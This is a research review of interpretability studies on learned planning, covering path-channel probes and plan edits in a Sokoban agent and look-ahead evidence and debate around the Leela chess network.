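The single-square baseline is easy to beat, because one square of the raw board contains nothing about its surroundings. The 3×3 baseline is a fairer comparison, and it scores about twice as high. Giving the network's probe a 3×3 patch helps much less, raising the score for the agent's direction in layer 3 only from 0.85 to 0.90. By that layer, the network has gathered most of the relevant information from the rest of the board into each square.

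Bush and colleagues also tested whether the network stores its plan as a list of its next ten actions. Probes for these actions read a whole layer at once and had 10,240 weights, but they beat their baseline only slightly. The network seems to store its plan as directions tied to squares on the board rather than as a list of actions.

A high probe score doesn't show that the network uses the information. A probe can also predict the path of an agent that acts from habit, using any activations that correlate with those habits. Even when an agent plans, the probe may rely on features that accompany the plan but don't affect the next move. To show that the network uses the arrows, researchers have to change them and see whether the agent's behavior changes to match.

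### Plans that change when a route is closed

With a probe on every square, Bush and colleagues could draw the arrows after each tick and watch a plan develop. Lines of arrows grow forward from the boxes and backward from the targets until they meet, often several at a time. In one level, the arrows first lead a box down a short corridor. This can't work, because the box would keep the agent from getting behind it and cut off another box. Over the next few ticks, the arrows shift to a longer route that avoids the corridor. In other levels, the arrows lead two boxes to the same target at first, then redirect one of them.

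The researchers also changed levels during play. When they added a wall across a planned route, the arrows moved to another route in all five published examples. When they removed a wall to open a shorter route, the plan switched to it in three of five. They suggest that the network treats some routes as finished and stops improving them. When they deleted the agent from the board, the arrows still linked boxes to targets, though in some levels the arrows later disappeared.

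These are selected examples, mostly from levels designed to make plans easy to see, so they don't show how often the network corrects itself. In one of two quantitative tests, the agent was given five thinking steps, which add 15 ticks, in each of 1,000 levels. The arrows predicted the agent's eventual actions more accurately as the ticks went by.

In the other test, a box stands beside a target at the entrance to a dead-end corridor, with another box and target at the far end. Pushing the near box onto its target earns a point but seals the corridor, so the agent has to push that box out of the way instead. Bush and colleagues built 80 of these levels for each of four corridor lengths and counted the thinking steps the agent needed to solve at least half of the levels at each length. It needed none for corridors of 2 squares, one for 6, two for 10 and three for 14.

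We'd expect this pattern if a path has to grow back from the far end of the corridor before it can conflict with the tempting push. But a vaguer warning signal that spread along the corridor square by square would produce the same pattern. The timing shows that the decision depends on information from far away. The researchers also watched the arrows grow back toward the entrance, which suggests that this information is a path.

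### Inserting a different plan

To test whether the arrows affect the agent's moves, Bush and colleagues edited them during play. The weights wₖ that a probe uses to detect an answer also point out a direction in which to change the activations. To insert an arrow on a square, they added the weights for that arrow to the square's activations:

g′ = g + wₖ

They tried this in 200 levels with a short and a long path for the agent, and 200 more with a short and a long route for a box. They made each set by rotating and reflecting 25 original designs. Without intervention, the agent always takes the shorter option. The researchers inserted "never" along the shorter option and a single arrow at the start of the longer one, and counted a success only if the agent then solved the level using the longer option. As a control, they made the same edits with random weights of similar size.

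| Layer edited | Agent takes the long path | Control | Box takes the long route | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

In the control, random edits sent the agent the long way in about 30% of cases, so the 56% success rate for boxes in layer 1 is much less impressive than it looks. The results for layer 3 are strong for both kinds of level. When the researchers inserted only the first arrow of the long route, the probes showed the network filling in the rest.

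A disturbance can easily make an agent play worse, so an edit that makes it play better is more convincing evidence. Bush and colleagues built 200 more corridor traps that the agent never solved without thinking steps. An arrow leading the agent into the corridor, or one pushing the near box aside, could help it solve levels it would otherwise fail, much as extra time did. The effect depended on the layer. In layer 2, the agent's arrow worked well, but the box's arrow did no better than random edits.

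The agent is easier to steer in handmade levels than in ordinary ones. Taufeeque and colleagues edited similar plans at 24,000 points in hard levels, adjusting the size of each edit. Editing the box arrows changed the agent's behavior as intended in 49.3% of cases. Because some pushes would obviously have trapped the box, they also counted how often it could be sent in at least one of the three other directions, which was 82.5% of cases. Editing the agent's own arrows worked in only 7.1% of cases, or 20.7% by the looser measure, even though the probe predicted the agent's direction fairly well, with an F1 of 72.3%. Much of what that probe detects has little influence on the next move in these levels, probably because the plan for the boxes largely determines where the agent walks.

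### When the plans appear in training

If the network uses extra thinking time to improve the arrows, then the arrows and the benefit from extra time should develop together. Bush and colleagues saved a copy of their network every million steps for the first 50 million of its 250 million training steps. They trained new probes for each copy and counted how many more of 1,000 medium-difficulty levels it solved with five thinking steps than with none. The copies with clearer arrows gained more from the extra time. The network became able to improve the arrows while standing still at about the same stage of training.

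Many abilities improve early in training, so these two could develop together without one causing the other. The edits are better evidence of a connection.

In the longer, two-billion-step training run by Taufeeque and colleagues, most of the benefit from extra time appeared within the first 70 million steps. After about 200 million steps, the benefit held steady on hard levels and slowly declined on medium ones. The researchers speculate that the network got better at judging for itself when to pause.

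### How the network builds a path

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues showed that much of the plan can be read without probes. They inspected all 96 channels in the network's memory (32 in each of three layers) and found 59 that hold parts of paths. In 20 of these, a high value on a square means a box on that square will move in a particular direction. Another ten do the same for the agent, and 29 combine several directions. Of the other 37 channels, eight mark objects such as targets, eight pick out the next action, and 21 have no clear meaning.

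Short-term path channels hold moves for roughly the next ten steps, while long-term channels hold moves that are 10 to 50 steps away. This lets the network plan for two boxes that have to cross the same square in different directions. The later push stays in a long-term channel until the earlier one is over, then moves into a short-term channel.

To check their labels, Taufeeque and colleagues erased what selected channels had carried over from the previous step and let the network recompute it from the current board. Erasing the 59 path channels lowered the solve rate by 57.6%, and erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%. Part of that difference could come from erasing more channels, so they also erased random sets of 37 path channels, and the solve rate fell by 41.3%. Directly editing the box channels changed the agent's move as intended in 86.3% of tests, slightly more often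 than edits made with the earlier probe. They think the probes gave weight to channels that only happened to correlate with the plan.

They then examined the kernels that connect these channels. The network builds a path roughly as follows:

1. Kernels that read the picture of the board put positive values in the path channels next to boxes, targets and the agent.
2. Other kernels extend each path one square at a time, forward from a box and backward from a target. Separate kernels turn corners, but their weights are smaller, so a path goes straight on while it can.
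3. Walls and other obstacles put negative values in the path channels, which stop a path from running into them. The kernels that extend paths also carry negative values back along a path, which erases a route that has reached a dead end.
4. When a square has arrows in more than one direction, each arrow suppresses the others and the strongest survives.

The second step contains a small piece of a world model. A kernel that extends a rightward path moves the activation one square to the right, just as a push to the right moves a box. The network learned this piece in training, since its designers did not build in a world model.

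Taufeeque and colleagues tested the third step by making the negative values at walls positive. In one level, the planned path then went through a wall. They also examined cases from 512 levels in which a path had been about to lose most of its strength next to a negative square. The change prevented this loss in 85.1% of cases in long-term channels and 48.9% in short-term ones. The lower figure is expected because short-term channels also use negative values to choose between directions.

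### One level worked by hand

A small level with one box shows how these steps fit together. There are also walls all around the outside.

| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | | agent | | |
| 3 | | box | | |
| 2 | wall | | wall | |
| 1 | wall | | wall | target |

The agent stands directly above the box, so a step down would push the box to b2. That would lose the level, because with walls on both sides, the agent could never get below the box to push it back up. The solution is to walk around to a3, push the box right twice to d3, walk around to d4 and push it down twice.

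This example uses invented numbers to keep the arithmetic simple, and the real network spreads this work over many channels. Suppose an arrow normally has a strength of 1, but the arrow pointing right from the box has a strength of only 0.9. The real network also has small biases between directions. In each round, every path grows by one square.

| Round | Path down from the box | Path right from the box | Path back from the target |
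|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b3 down: 1 | b3 right: 0.9 | d2 down |
| 2 | b2 down: 1 | c3 right | d3 down |
| 3 | b1 down: 1 − 3 = −2 | joined to the target's path | joined to the box's path |
| 4 | b2 down: 1 − 2 = −1 | unchanged | unchanged |
| 5 | b3 down: 1 − 1 = 0 | b3 right: 0.9, the stronger arrow | unchanged |

By round 2, the arrow at c3 sends the box to d3, which the path from the target has already reached, so the route is complete. But the downward arrow at the box is still slightly stronger. In round 3, the downward path reaches the bottom of the passage, where the walls contribute −3. This negative value moves back up one square per round until it cancels the downward arrow at the box in round 5, leaving only the arrow pointing right.

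If the agent had to move after round 2, it would step down and lose. A few more rounds of computation save the level, and the agent could get them by standing still or by walking to c4 and back. (The example leaves out the extra strength that a path gains when its two halves join, which would help the right route win sooner.)

A stored rule against pushing boxes into narrow dead ends would also solve this level. But researchers have found the kernels that extend paths, and have changed the plan by interfering with the negative values, which suggests that the network does something like the calculation above.

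### Whether the network compares plans

The network finds a route that works, but it doesn't seem to calculate how good each route is. Taufeeque and colleagues loaded its memory with two unfinished routes from a box to a target, one 13 squares long and the other 7. The network chose the longer route when both had two squares left to go, and the shorter route when the longer one had three squares left and the shorter one had two. The agent normally takes short routes because they connect first, and nothing in the path channels seems to keep track of the penalty for each step.

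In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that the network doesn't search by generating several plans and choosing the one with the highest predicted value. They couldn't find a separate value for each plan, and the number of thinking steps a level required was unrelated to the number of positions that A*, a standard search algorithm, had to examine to solve it. The later study weakens part of this conclusion because it includes a level where two complete routes are active at the same time until one suppresses the other. The network is in a sense comparing the routes, but by the strengths of two arrows rather than by predicted values.

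Whether the network meets all three conditions for planning depends on what counts as evaluating a plan. It forms routes, drops those that lead to dead ends, and acts on what remains. It seems reasonable to call this evaluation, since the most important consequence of a route in Sokoban is whether the box arrives. Taufeeque and colleagues go further. They compare the strength of a path to a value estimate, and so present the network as an example of a mesa-optimizer, a trained system that pursues a goal through its own reasoning. That label requires a broad notion of value, because the network can choose a 13-square route over a 7-square one.

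### Larger boards and unusual levels

The network's kernels work the same way on a board of any size, but its final stage only fits the 10×10 boards used in training (8×8 plus the outer walls). Taufeeque and colleagues replaced that stage with small probes that read the next action. The probes' output matched the original stage's 77.9% of the time on medium levels, so the replacement handicaps the agent somewhat. They tested the modified network on puzzle collections made for people. It solved 221 of 486 levels that fit within 10×10, 38 of 203 that were larger in one dimension and 64 of 484 that were larger in both. Some of the levels it solved had three to four times the area and number of boxes it had seen in training.

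The agent can still fail simply because a board is too large, though. In a simple zigzag level, where it has to push boxes through a series of long lanes, it succeeded on boards up to 15×15 and failed on every larger one, however many thinking steps it got. Taufeeque and colleagues later traced the failure to activation that fades as a path gets longer. On large boards, the plan didn't extend beyond 10 to 15 squares. When they made the weights that update the memory 1.2 times as large, the network solved zigzags up to 25×25 and a different kind of level at 40×40. Larger factors could make the activations chaotic. The repair is good evidence that they understood the mechanism, because they saw the paths fade and then strengthened the kernels that extend them.

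More thinking doesn't always help. The agent needed 128 thinking steps to solve one level from the puzzle collections, but it solved another with up to 16 steps and failed it with 32 or more.

The same structure appeared in four other DRC networks that Taufeeque and colleagues trained from different random starting points, so it isn't an accident of one training run. Networks of other designs may work differently. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues also probed a network with no memory and found similar arrows, with an F1 of 84.5%. This network computes its plan from scratch at every move, improving it from layer to layer, so standing still doesn't improve the plan. A network can therefore contain a readable plan even if it fails the extra-time test.

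Several things about the DRC remain unexplained. It sometimes pushes one box part of the way, works on another and then returns to the first, which saves walking, but nobody knows how it decides when to switch. Moving the agent by one square, or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle, sometimes changes the chosen plan for no apparent reason. Negative values at walls also can't fully explain the corrections that Bush and colleagues observed, because in some of those levels the box's route was clear but the agent couldn't get behind the box. The corrections also sometimes fail, as in one level where the agent tries indefinitely to put two boxes on the same target.

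## Look-ahead inside the chess network Leela

Leela's policy network turns a chess position into move probabilities in one forward pass, so any look-ahead has to fit into its 15 layers and 109 million parameters. It can't run through its layers several times before a move or keep unfinished plans in memory, as the Sokoban network does. Jenner and colleagues chose to study it partly because its developers built it to win games, not for research.

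Leela is a transformer, a network that divides its input into units called tokens. Its tokens are the 64 squares of the board, whereas a language model's are words or parts of words. The network keeps 768 numbers for each square and updates them in each layer. At the start, these numbers describe the piece on the square and the squares a piece could reach from there. After the last layer, the network scores each possible move using only the numbers for the square the piece leaves and the square it lands on, called the target square. Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network might store future moves in the same way, on the squares where they happen.

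Squares exchange information through attention heads, 24 in each layer and 360 in total. For every pair of squares, a head calculates an attention weight that sets how much the first square receives from the second. Each head therefore has 64 × 64 = 4,096 attention weights in each position, or about 1.5 million across all heads.

The original network takes in earlier positions from the game as well as the current one. Jenner and colleagues retrained it slightly to need only the current position, so that they could alter a position without inventing a history for it. The retrained network played as well as before.

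### Puzzles that a weak network can't solve

In one of the paper's puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, and Black's only reply is to take it with the pawn on h7. That opens the h-file, and White's rook moves from d4 to h4 with checkmate. The first two half-moves both land on g6, and the third lands on h4. Without the third half-move, White has simply lost a knight.

Jenner and colleagues wanted puzzles like this, where a player probably has to consider what comes later. They started with 900,000 puzzles from Lichess, each with a single winning move and a principal variation of at least three half-moves, and filtered them in three ways:

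1. They discarded a puzzle if a weak network with 390,000 parameters gave more than 10% probability to any of the solver's moves.
2. They kept it only if Leela gave at least 50% to every one of the solver's moves.
3. They also required the weak network to give at least 50% to the opponent's reply, so that there was one obvious continuation to look for.

About 22,500 puzzles, or 2.5%, remained. The first filter made a big difference. In a post about the project, Jenner and colleagues describe earlier results on ordinary tactical puzzles as noisy, often with small effects, probably because pattern matching was enough to solve many of them.

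The filtering also left a higher proportion of sacrifices. In 83% of the remaining puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the square the solver has just moved to, as on g6, compared with 47% in the original collection. Most of the effects described below are stronger in puzzles with such a reply than in the rest.

### Activation patching

Activation patching replaces part of a network's activations with those from another input, to measure how much that part matters to the output. Here it works as follows:

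1. Run the network on the puzzle and note the probability of the winning move.
2. Run it on a slightly altered board where that move no longer works, and save the activations.
3. Run it on the original puzzle again, but at one square in one layer, swap in the 768 numbers from the altered board. Let the remaining layers continue as usual.
4. Measure how far the probability of the winning move has fallen.

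A large fall means that this square, at this layer, held information that the network needed and that differed between the two boards.

Jenner and colleagues measured the fall in log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability the network assigns to the winning move. A probability of 50% has log odds of 0, so a fall of 1.88 lowers it to 1 / (1 + e^1.88), or about 13%. A probability of 90% has log odds of about 2.20, so the same fall leaves 0.32, or about 58%. The drop is about 37 percentage points in the first case and 32 in the second.

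If the altered board differs too much from the original, patching almost any square will disrupt Leela's output, and the results will be weak evidence of look-ahead. So Jenner and colleagues generated a few hundred small changes for each puzzle by adding a pawn, removing a pawn, or moving some other piece to an empty square. They kept a change only if it cut Leela's probability for the winning move to below 10% while lowering the weak network's log odds for that move by no more than 0.2 (from 5% to about 4%, for example). They also dropped changes that made the position much better for the solver, since these often created a different strong move, such as capturing a queen. From the rest, they chose the change that affected the weak network's move probabilities least.

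In the example, the altered square is h6, which lies between the rook's future square and the Black king on h8. In early layers, where the two boards hardly differ anywhere else, patching h6 does the most damage. In the middle layers, patching h4 does the most damage. In late layers, it is g6, because the network scores the knight move partly from the numbers stored there.

The same sequence appears across the whole set of puzzles. When Jenner and colleagues patched the target square of the third half-move in layer 10, the log odds of the winning move fell by 1.88 on average. They also patched the other squares, leaving out the altered square and the first half-move's target. Even the most damaging of these 61 squares in each puzzle lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average, enough to reduce a 50% probability to 37%.

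Patching the target square of the opponent's reply (the second half-move) had no comparable effect when that target was a separate square. Jenner and colleagues aren't sure why. The reply may be too obvious in these puzzles to need much computation, or hiding the opponent's best reply may not make the solver's first move look any worse.

### Removing a single attention weight

If the network uses what it stores on h4 to choose the knight move, that information has to get from h4 to g6. To find the route, Jenner and colleagues patched the output of each attention head separately. Patching L12H12 (head 12 in layer 12) had a much larger average effect than patching any other head. In 29.8% of puzzles, the largest of this head's 4,096 attention weights was the one carrying information from the third half-move's target to the first's. They describe this as moving information "backward in time",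 from a later move to the present one.

They then tested that weight by ablation. As the network processed each puzzle, they set only this weight in L12H12 to zero and let the network finish. In more than 10% of puzzles, the log odds of the winning move fell by more than 1.5, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 18%. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero together did much less harm.

Removing a single weight out of 1.5 million can have a strikingly large effect, but the effect was smaller in most puzzles, and the head seems to specialize in sacrifices. In the 17% of puzzles where the opponent's reply lands on a different square, removing the head's other 4,095 weights did more harm than removing that one.

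A second ablation had large effects in a larger share of the puzzles it covered. Many of Leela's heads connect squares that a particular piece could move between. Jenner and colleagues found 22 such heads for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. If the third half-move puts a rook on h4, the rook heads might help the network determine what the rook can do from there. To test this, they blocked information from the third half-move's target square from passing through the heads for the piece that lands there. They left the connection to the piece's starting square intact, so that the network could still represent the move but not its consequences.

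*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* reports an experiment that used only puzzles with more than three half-moves, where the third still had consequences to come. Blocking the relevant square in the attention heads for the type of piece being moved lowered the log odds of the winning move by at least 1.5 in 60% of these puzzles. Blocking the heads for other types of piece, or blocking a random square, had little effect. This is the closest the paper comes to showing that the network computes what a future move would achieve.

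### Reading the third half-move

Jenner and colleagues also trained a probe to read the third half-move from the activations. It gives each square y a score,

score(y) = (U h_y) · (V h₁) + c

where h_y is the list of 768 numbers at square y, h₁ is the list at the first half-move's target, and U and V each reduce a list to 32 numbers. The probe learns U, V and c from 70% of the puzzles and then predicts the highest-scoring square in the rest. They copied this form from the way an attention head calculates its weights, since L12H12 seemed to pick out the same square. A second probe works out which square the piece comes from.

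After layer 12, the first probe found the target square of the third half-move in 92% of puzzles. A control probe of the same kind, trained on a copy of Leela with random weights, found it in 15%. So the first probe isn't solving the puzzles by itself, and most of the information it uses must come from Leela's training.

As with the Sokoban probes, reading a move from the network's activations doesn't show that the network uses it. Patching and ablation show that the network uses something, but it takes some interpretation to conclude that it is a future move, as Jenner explained to the podcast host Filan in *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead*.

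### What the experiments leave open

Jenner and colleagues list four limitations. They can't say exactly how the network looks ahead. It might start from a checkmate it could give later and work out how to prepare it, or it might start from possible first moves and consider what follows each one. They tested only one line of play, so they didn't show that the network compares different lines. They used unusually complicated positions, and chess may favor look-ahead more than most tasks do.

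Jenner told Filan that the effects are often large where they occur, but that some puzzles show none, even after all the filtering. Jenner guesses that the network always looks ahead to some extent, but that this often makes no difference because simpler rules already give the answer. Look-ahead can also fail to produce the right move. Sandmann and colleagues found similar signs of it in 8,648 puzzles that the network gets wrong.

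In Sokoban, Bush and colleagues inserted a different plan and the agent followed it. Nothing equivalent has been shown for Leela. Jenner had no result in which an edit made the network switch to a different move chosen by the experimenter. Subtracting what the probe detects often makes Leela play worse, but so do random changes of similar size.

There is good evidence for two of the three conditions for planning: that Leela represents part of a sequence of future moves, and that this representation affects its choice of move. The evidence is weaker for the third, that it evaluates the sequence by predicting where it leads. The ablation of the piece heads suggests that it does something like this, but doesn't show that it judges the final position.

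### Longer lines

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the tests to the fifth and seventh half-moves. The fifth half-move's target square had a noticeable effect in most types of puzzle, while the seventh's had only a small one. A probe could read the seventh half-move's square only slightly better in Leela than in a network with random weights, so seven half-moves seem to be near the limit of Leela's look-ahead.

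The effects depended heavily on the type of position. Cruz sorted puzzles by which half-moves land on the same square, labeling a puzzle 112 when the first two share a square and the third lands elsewhere, and 123 when all three squares differ. The knight sacrifice on g6 is type 112. L12H12 mattered most in puzzles of type 112, and no single head had a strong effect in those of type 123. L12H12 was also more important when the line ended in checkmate, while another head in the same layer, L12H17, was more important when it didn't.

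Three consecutive half-moves (one by the solver, the reply, and the solver's next) gave a fairly regular pattern.

| Where the half-moves land | Effect of patching the last square |
|---|---|
| The reply lands on the solver's square, and the next half-move lands elsewhere | Strong |
| All three land on different squares | Moderate |
| The reply lands elsewhere, and the next half-move lands on the reply's square | Weak |

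The same order appeared for half-moves 1 to 3 and 3 to 5, and to some extent for 5 to 7. In some puzzles, L12H12 also carried information back from the fifth half-move, sometimes to the third and sometimes directly to the first. So the network seems to reuse a mechanism at different distances into the future, which is more expected of a general procedure than of a collection of separately memorized combinations. But the order has exceptions, and the mechanism is still quite specialized, since it depends heavily on which pieces land where and on whether mate is coming.

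Cruz's probes also decoded the opponent's replies with high accuracy, even though patching the squares of those replies had little effect. The network therefore contains more of the line than patching reveals, though it may not use all of it to choose a move.

### Several moves at once

To find out whether Leela considers more than one line, Cruz looked for puzzles in which it gave each of two first moves a probability of at least 30% and then gave each continuation at least 70%. Neither continuation could be a quick checkmate, and the first and third half-moves of the two lines had to land on four different squares. About 600 of roughly four million puzzles qualified.

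Patching the first target square of one line made the other line's first move more likely, which is expected because the probabilities must add up to 100%. Patching the third half-move's square in one line often had the same effect. This is more informative, since it means the network was using a later move from each of the two lines during one forward pass. The effects were smaller than in the single-line tests, and the results come from groups of only 36 to 111 puzzles.

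Jenner described a related test to Filan that is not in the paper. In a few positions with two ways to start a checkmate, interfering with one left the network's estimate of its winning chances high. Interfering with both lowered the estimate by more than the two separate effects combined. We would expect this if the network treats either checkmate as enough to win. The result would be good evidence of comparison between lines if it held across many positions, but Jenner and colleagues had no easy way to find enough suitable ones.

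Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, studied a newer and stronger Leela network called BT4. They trained replacement layers that approximate BT4's own layers with a large set of features, only a few of which are active on any square. Many features have a recognizable meaning, such as the squares that an opposing rook defends. For each of the two most probable moves in a position, they removed features one at a time and kept the 100 that most affected the move's probability. They then compared the two sets:

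overlap = features in both sets / features in either set

The average overlap was 7.05%, so the two moves shared about 13 of their 100 features. In positions where BT4 clearly preferred one move, overlap fell to 1.63%, or about three features. Removing an early feature in these positions changed the later features of the same move by 67.1% on average, but those of the other move by only 1.8%.

Lin and colleagues conclude that BT4 processes candidate moves in parallel. That seems right, but it isn't the same as looking ahead along several lines of play. The network scores a move from the squares where it starts and lands, so the scores of two moves in different parts of the board would depend on mostly different features even if the network did not look ahead.

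One of Lin and colleagues' examples is evidence against calculation, because BT4's probability for a checkmating move depended on a pawn that a player who had worked out the checkmate would ignore. White can checkmate immediately by taking a pawn on h7 with the queen, but BT4 gave this move a probability of only 28.8%. When Lin and colleagues copied the feature for squares defended by Black's rook onto h7, the probability fell to 9.3%, as it should if Black could defend that square. But when they removed White's own pawn on g2, which has no part in the checkmate, the probability rose to 91.7%.

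### The case for multi-move patterns

The LessWrong forum user p.b. raised the strongest objection in comments on the post by Jenner and colleagues, arguing that all of their evidence fits a network that recognizes multi-move patterns and never calculates.

The knight sacrifice shows how this could work. During training, the network might learn that a knight move to g6 is often good when the enemy king is on h8, another piece covers g8, and a rook or queen can reach the h-file. It would also learn exceptions from cases where the combination fails, such as when a black bishop on d2 can go back to h6 and block the check, or when a black knight on g2 guards h4. After enough games, the network would have a detailed pattern for recognizing when the sacrifice works.

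To use this pattern, the network has to determine whether the rook can safely reach h4. It would naturally store the answer on h4, so patching that square would make the knight move less likely. An attention head would have to carry the answer to g6, and a probe could find h4 because it is part of the pattern. The results would look much as they did in the experiments, even though the network had never gone through the moves and judged the final position. For p.b., the question is how the network arrived at the information, and showing that it is there can't answer that.

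This dispute is partly about what counts as look-ahead. A network that represents the rook's move to h4 and relies on it is looking ahead in a weak sense, even if it learned the whole combination as a pattern. For p.b., look-ahead requires a general procedure that predicts moves, follows them and assesses the resulting positions, including in combinations that never came up in training. This is close to how this report defines planning. The experiments by Jenner and colleagues could therefore establish look-ahead in the weak sense without answering p.b.'s objection.

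Jenner replied that there is no sharp line between the two. A network could learn the knight sacrifice for exactly these squares, or in a form that also works on the other side of the board. More generally still, it could learn that a pawn on h7 can't really protect g6 if capturing there exposes the king to checkmate, and apply this to pieces other than knights. Further steps like these could lead from a memorized position to a general algorithm without crossing an obvious boundary. Jenner places Leela somewhere in the middle and considers the attention heads the best evidence that it shares mechanisms across many kinds of position. Cruz's finding that L12H12 does similar work at different depths supports this.

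In reply, p.b. said that the objection doesn't need a sharp line, only some part of the range that is clearly pattern recognition and still produces the same results. This is a fair answer, and it means the experiments can't show where on the range Leela sits. Cruz likewise acknowledges being unable to tell true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

### A test on composed problems

In September 2024, p.b. published a test of the objection. If Leela's network picks the first move of a checkmate because it has worked out the checkmate, its value estimate should also predict a win. The estimate might be much lower if the network picks the move because the move fits a pattern.

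The test used composed problems, which are positions invented as puzzles. They are out-of-distribution in the sense that they don't come from games and often look unlike any positions that do. Composers also try to make the solution hard to guess. After collecting 193,704 problems from the website of a German association for chess composition, p.b. checked the solutions with Stockfish and removed problems with invented rules, which left 54,424. In many of these, White wins easily and the hard part is finding the fastest checkmate, which Leela wasn't trained to do. So p.b. kept only the 1,895 problems with exactly one winning move. Of these, 1,274 were checkmates in fewer than ten moves by White.

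The network chose the right first move in slightly more than half of the problems. It solved longer checkmates more often than shorter ones, though a person who calculates would find them harder. Its average estimate of White's winning chances was around 40% in the checkmate problems it solved and 30% in those it didn't, however long the checkmate was, whereas a person would be less sure of longer ones. When White was far behind in material, the estimate fell to almost zero even in problems the network had solved, although a player who had found the win would have ignored the missing pieces.

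The low estimates are good evidence that the network usually hadn't found the win. The result for length is weaker, because p.b. counted a problem as solved if the first move was right. As p.b. suggests, short checkmates may simply have more surprising first moves, since the composer has fewer later moves to make clever.

Puzzles from real games show the opposite pattern. Lin and colleagues report that BT4, without search, solved 99.6% of mates in one, 97.0% of mates in two, 89.0% of mates in three, 77.6% of mates in four and 70.7% of mates in five. This is what p.b. would expect of a player who calculates. But BT4 is a different network, and a network relying on stored patterns would also do worse on long combinations, because each one comes up less often in training. So difficulty that increases with length is poor evidence for either side.

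Jenner's main reply was that the composed problems were too hard. The network probably didn't understand many of them and got the first move right partly by luck, because the move looked natural for other reasons. Jenner and colleagues had tried to rule out such guesses by discarding puzzles that a much weaker network could solve. When Leela finds a first move that the weaker network misses, Leela is more likely to have detected the tactic behind the move. p.b. had considered the same filter but expected critics to say it selected puzzles that networks are bad at.

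In the filtered puzzles, Leela's moves and value estimates seem to rest on the same information. The conference version of the paper by Jenner and colleagues repeats the patching and ablation experiments, measuring the network's estimated chance of winning instead of the winning move's probability. Interfering with the third half-move's target square lowered this estimate too. That weakens the idea that the network picks these moves without representing them as winning, but it doesn't refute p.b.'s explanation, because a detailed pattern could raise both the move's probability and the value estimate.

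By the end, p.b. and Jenner disagreed less than their titles and summaries suggest. p.b. accepted that Leela might combine pattern recognition with some look-ahead, but ruled out that deliberate calculation accounts for a substantial part of its success. Jenner thought "ruling out" was too strong for a test on such unusual problems, but found it quite plausible that look-ahead accounts for only a small part of Leela's strength. Jenner also expected most of the network's parameters to store knowledge and patterns.

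p.b. and Jenner still disagreed about whether there is a turning point between patterns and algorithms. p.b. expects one because a network that improves by recognizing patterns has to store more and more of them, while a network with a search procedure needs fewer and should start to discard them at some stage of training. Small networks sometimes do this on toy problems, but p.b. doubts that Leela has. Jenner sees no such point. In Jenner's view, a network needs less stored knowledge as soon as it moves away from a lookup table toward an exhaustive tree search, and Leela is far from both.

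### An experiment that could separate the two

During the first exchange, p.b. proposed an experiment that depends on controlling what the network learns:

1. Train a network to do two things in every position: choose the best move, and say whether the player can force checkmate.
2. Pick one tactical pattern, such as the knight sacrifice followed by the rook's checkmate. Remove it from the training data for the checkmate question, but leave it in the data for choosing moves.
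3. Test whether the trained network recognizes that this pattern leads to forced checkmate.

The network will still have learned the right moves. If it looks ahead, it can follow them to the checkmate, but if it only recognizes patterns, it should miss the checkmate because it has never connected this pattern with one. p.b. expected the network to get few or none of these positions right.

Jenner expected the network to answer correctly for a narrow pattern but was much less sure about a broad one, such as every checkmate on the back rank. The result would also depend on how much computation the network shares between choosing moves and answering the checkmate question. If it shares nearly all of it, the part that answers the question can use whatever the move-choosing part has learned, but if it shares little, that part may have no access to the moves.

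These conditions make some results hard to interpret. Success on a narrow pattern would prove little, because the position would resemble other checkmates that the network had learned to label. Failure with two mostly separate parts would prove little as well. The informative case is a broad pattern in a network whose two tasks share most of their layers. A high success rate there would be difficult to explain by stored patterns, and a rate near zero would be difficult to reconcile with look-ahead. (p.b. also suggested retraining Leela on help mates, in which both sides cooperate to reach checkmate. But both of them thought that the results would be hard to interpret or would mostly reflect pattern recognition.)

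A version based on their example of the bishop on d2 would also measure how general the network's knowledge is. Researchers could train several networks from scratch on the same games, each with a larger gap in its training data than the last. The first network's data would include no examples of a bishop going back to h6 to block a rook's checkmate. The second's would include none of a bishop blocking one anywhere on the h-file, and the third's would include none of a bishop blocking a rook's checkmate at all. All three would still learn how bishops move and how other pieces block checks.

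In the test position for the knight sacrifice, a Black bishop stands on d2, and in the control position it stands on a square from which it can't reach h6. A network that follows the line to its end should reject the sacrifice in the test position and play it in the control, however large the gap. A network that depends on learned exceptions should start playing the sacrifice in both once the gap covers everything similar enough to help. Jenner and p.b. could then argue about the gap size at which this happens instead of about a definition.

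## When the network finds the winning move and plays another

The last of the three conditions for planning is that an agent's plans influence what it does. The original experiments on Leela used puzzles that it solves, where its look-ahead and its final choice agree. Puzzles that it fails are a harder test. Sandmann and colleagues found thousands in which the winning move ranks first partway through the network, but the network finally chooses a different move.

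### Reading a move from every layer

They found these puzzles with the logit lens, a technique first developed for language models. (Logits are the raw scores that a network converts into probabilities.) Each layer of a transformer adds its results to a running list of numbers, and a final stage turns the list into an answer. A researcher can feed the list from, say, layer 6 straight into the final stage to see the answer the network would give if it stopped there.

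Leela makes this harder because it rescales its numbers after every addition. Besides its attention heads, each layer has a feed-forward part, which works on each square separately. If h stands for the activations entering a layer, the layer computes

h′ = Norm(2.34h + Attention(h))

h″ = Norm(2.34h′ + FeedForward(h′))

where Norm brings the numbers into a standard range and multiplies each by a learned factor. Leela's layer numbers run from 0 to 14, so jumping from layer 6 to the final stage would skip 16 of these rescalings. Sandmann and colleagues instead set Attention and FeedForward to zero in the later layers and left the rescaling in place. They also removed the constants that the later layers would have added, though keeping some of these changed the share of puzzles solved at any layer by at most 2.7 percentage points.

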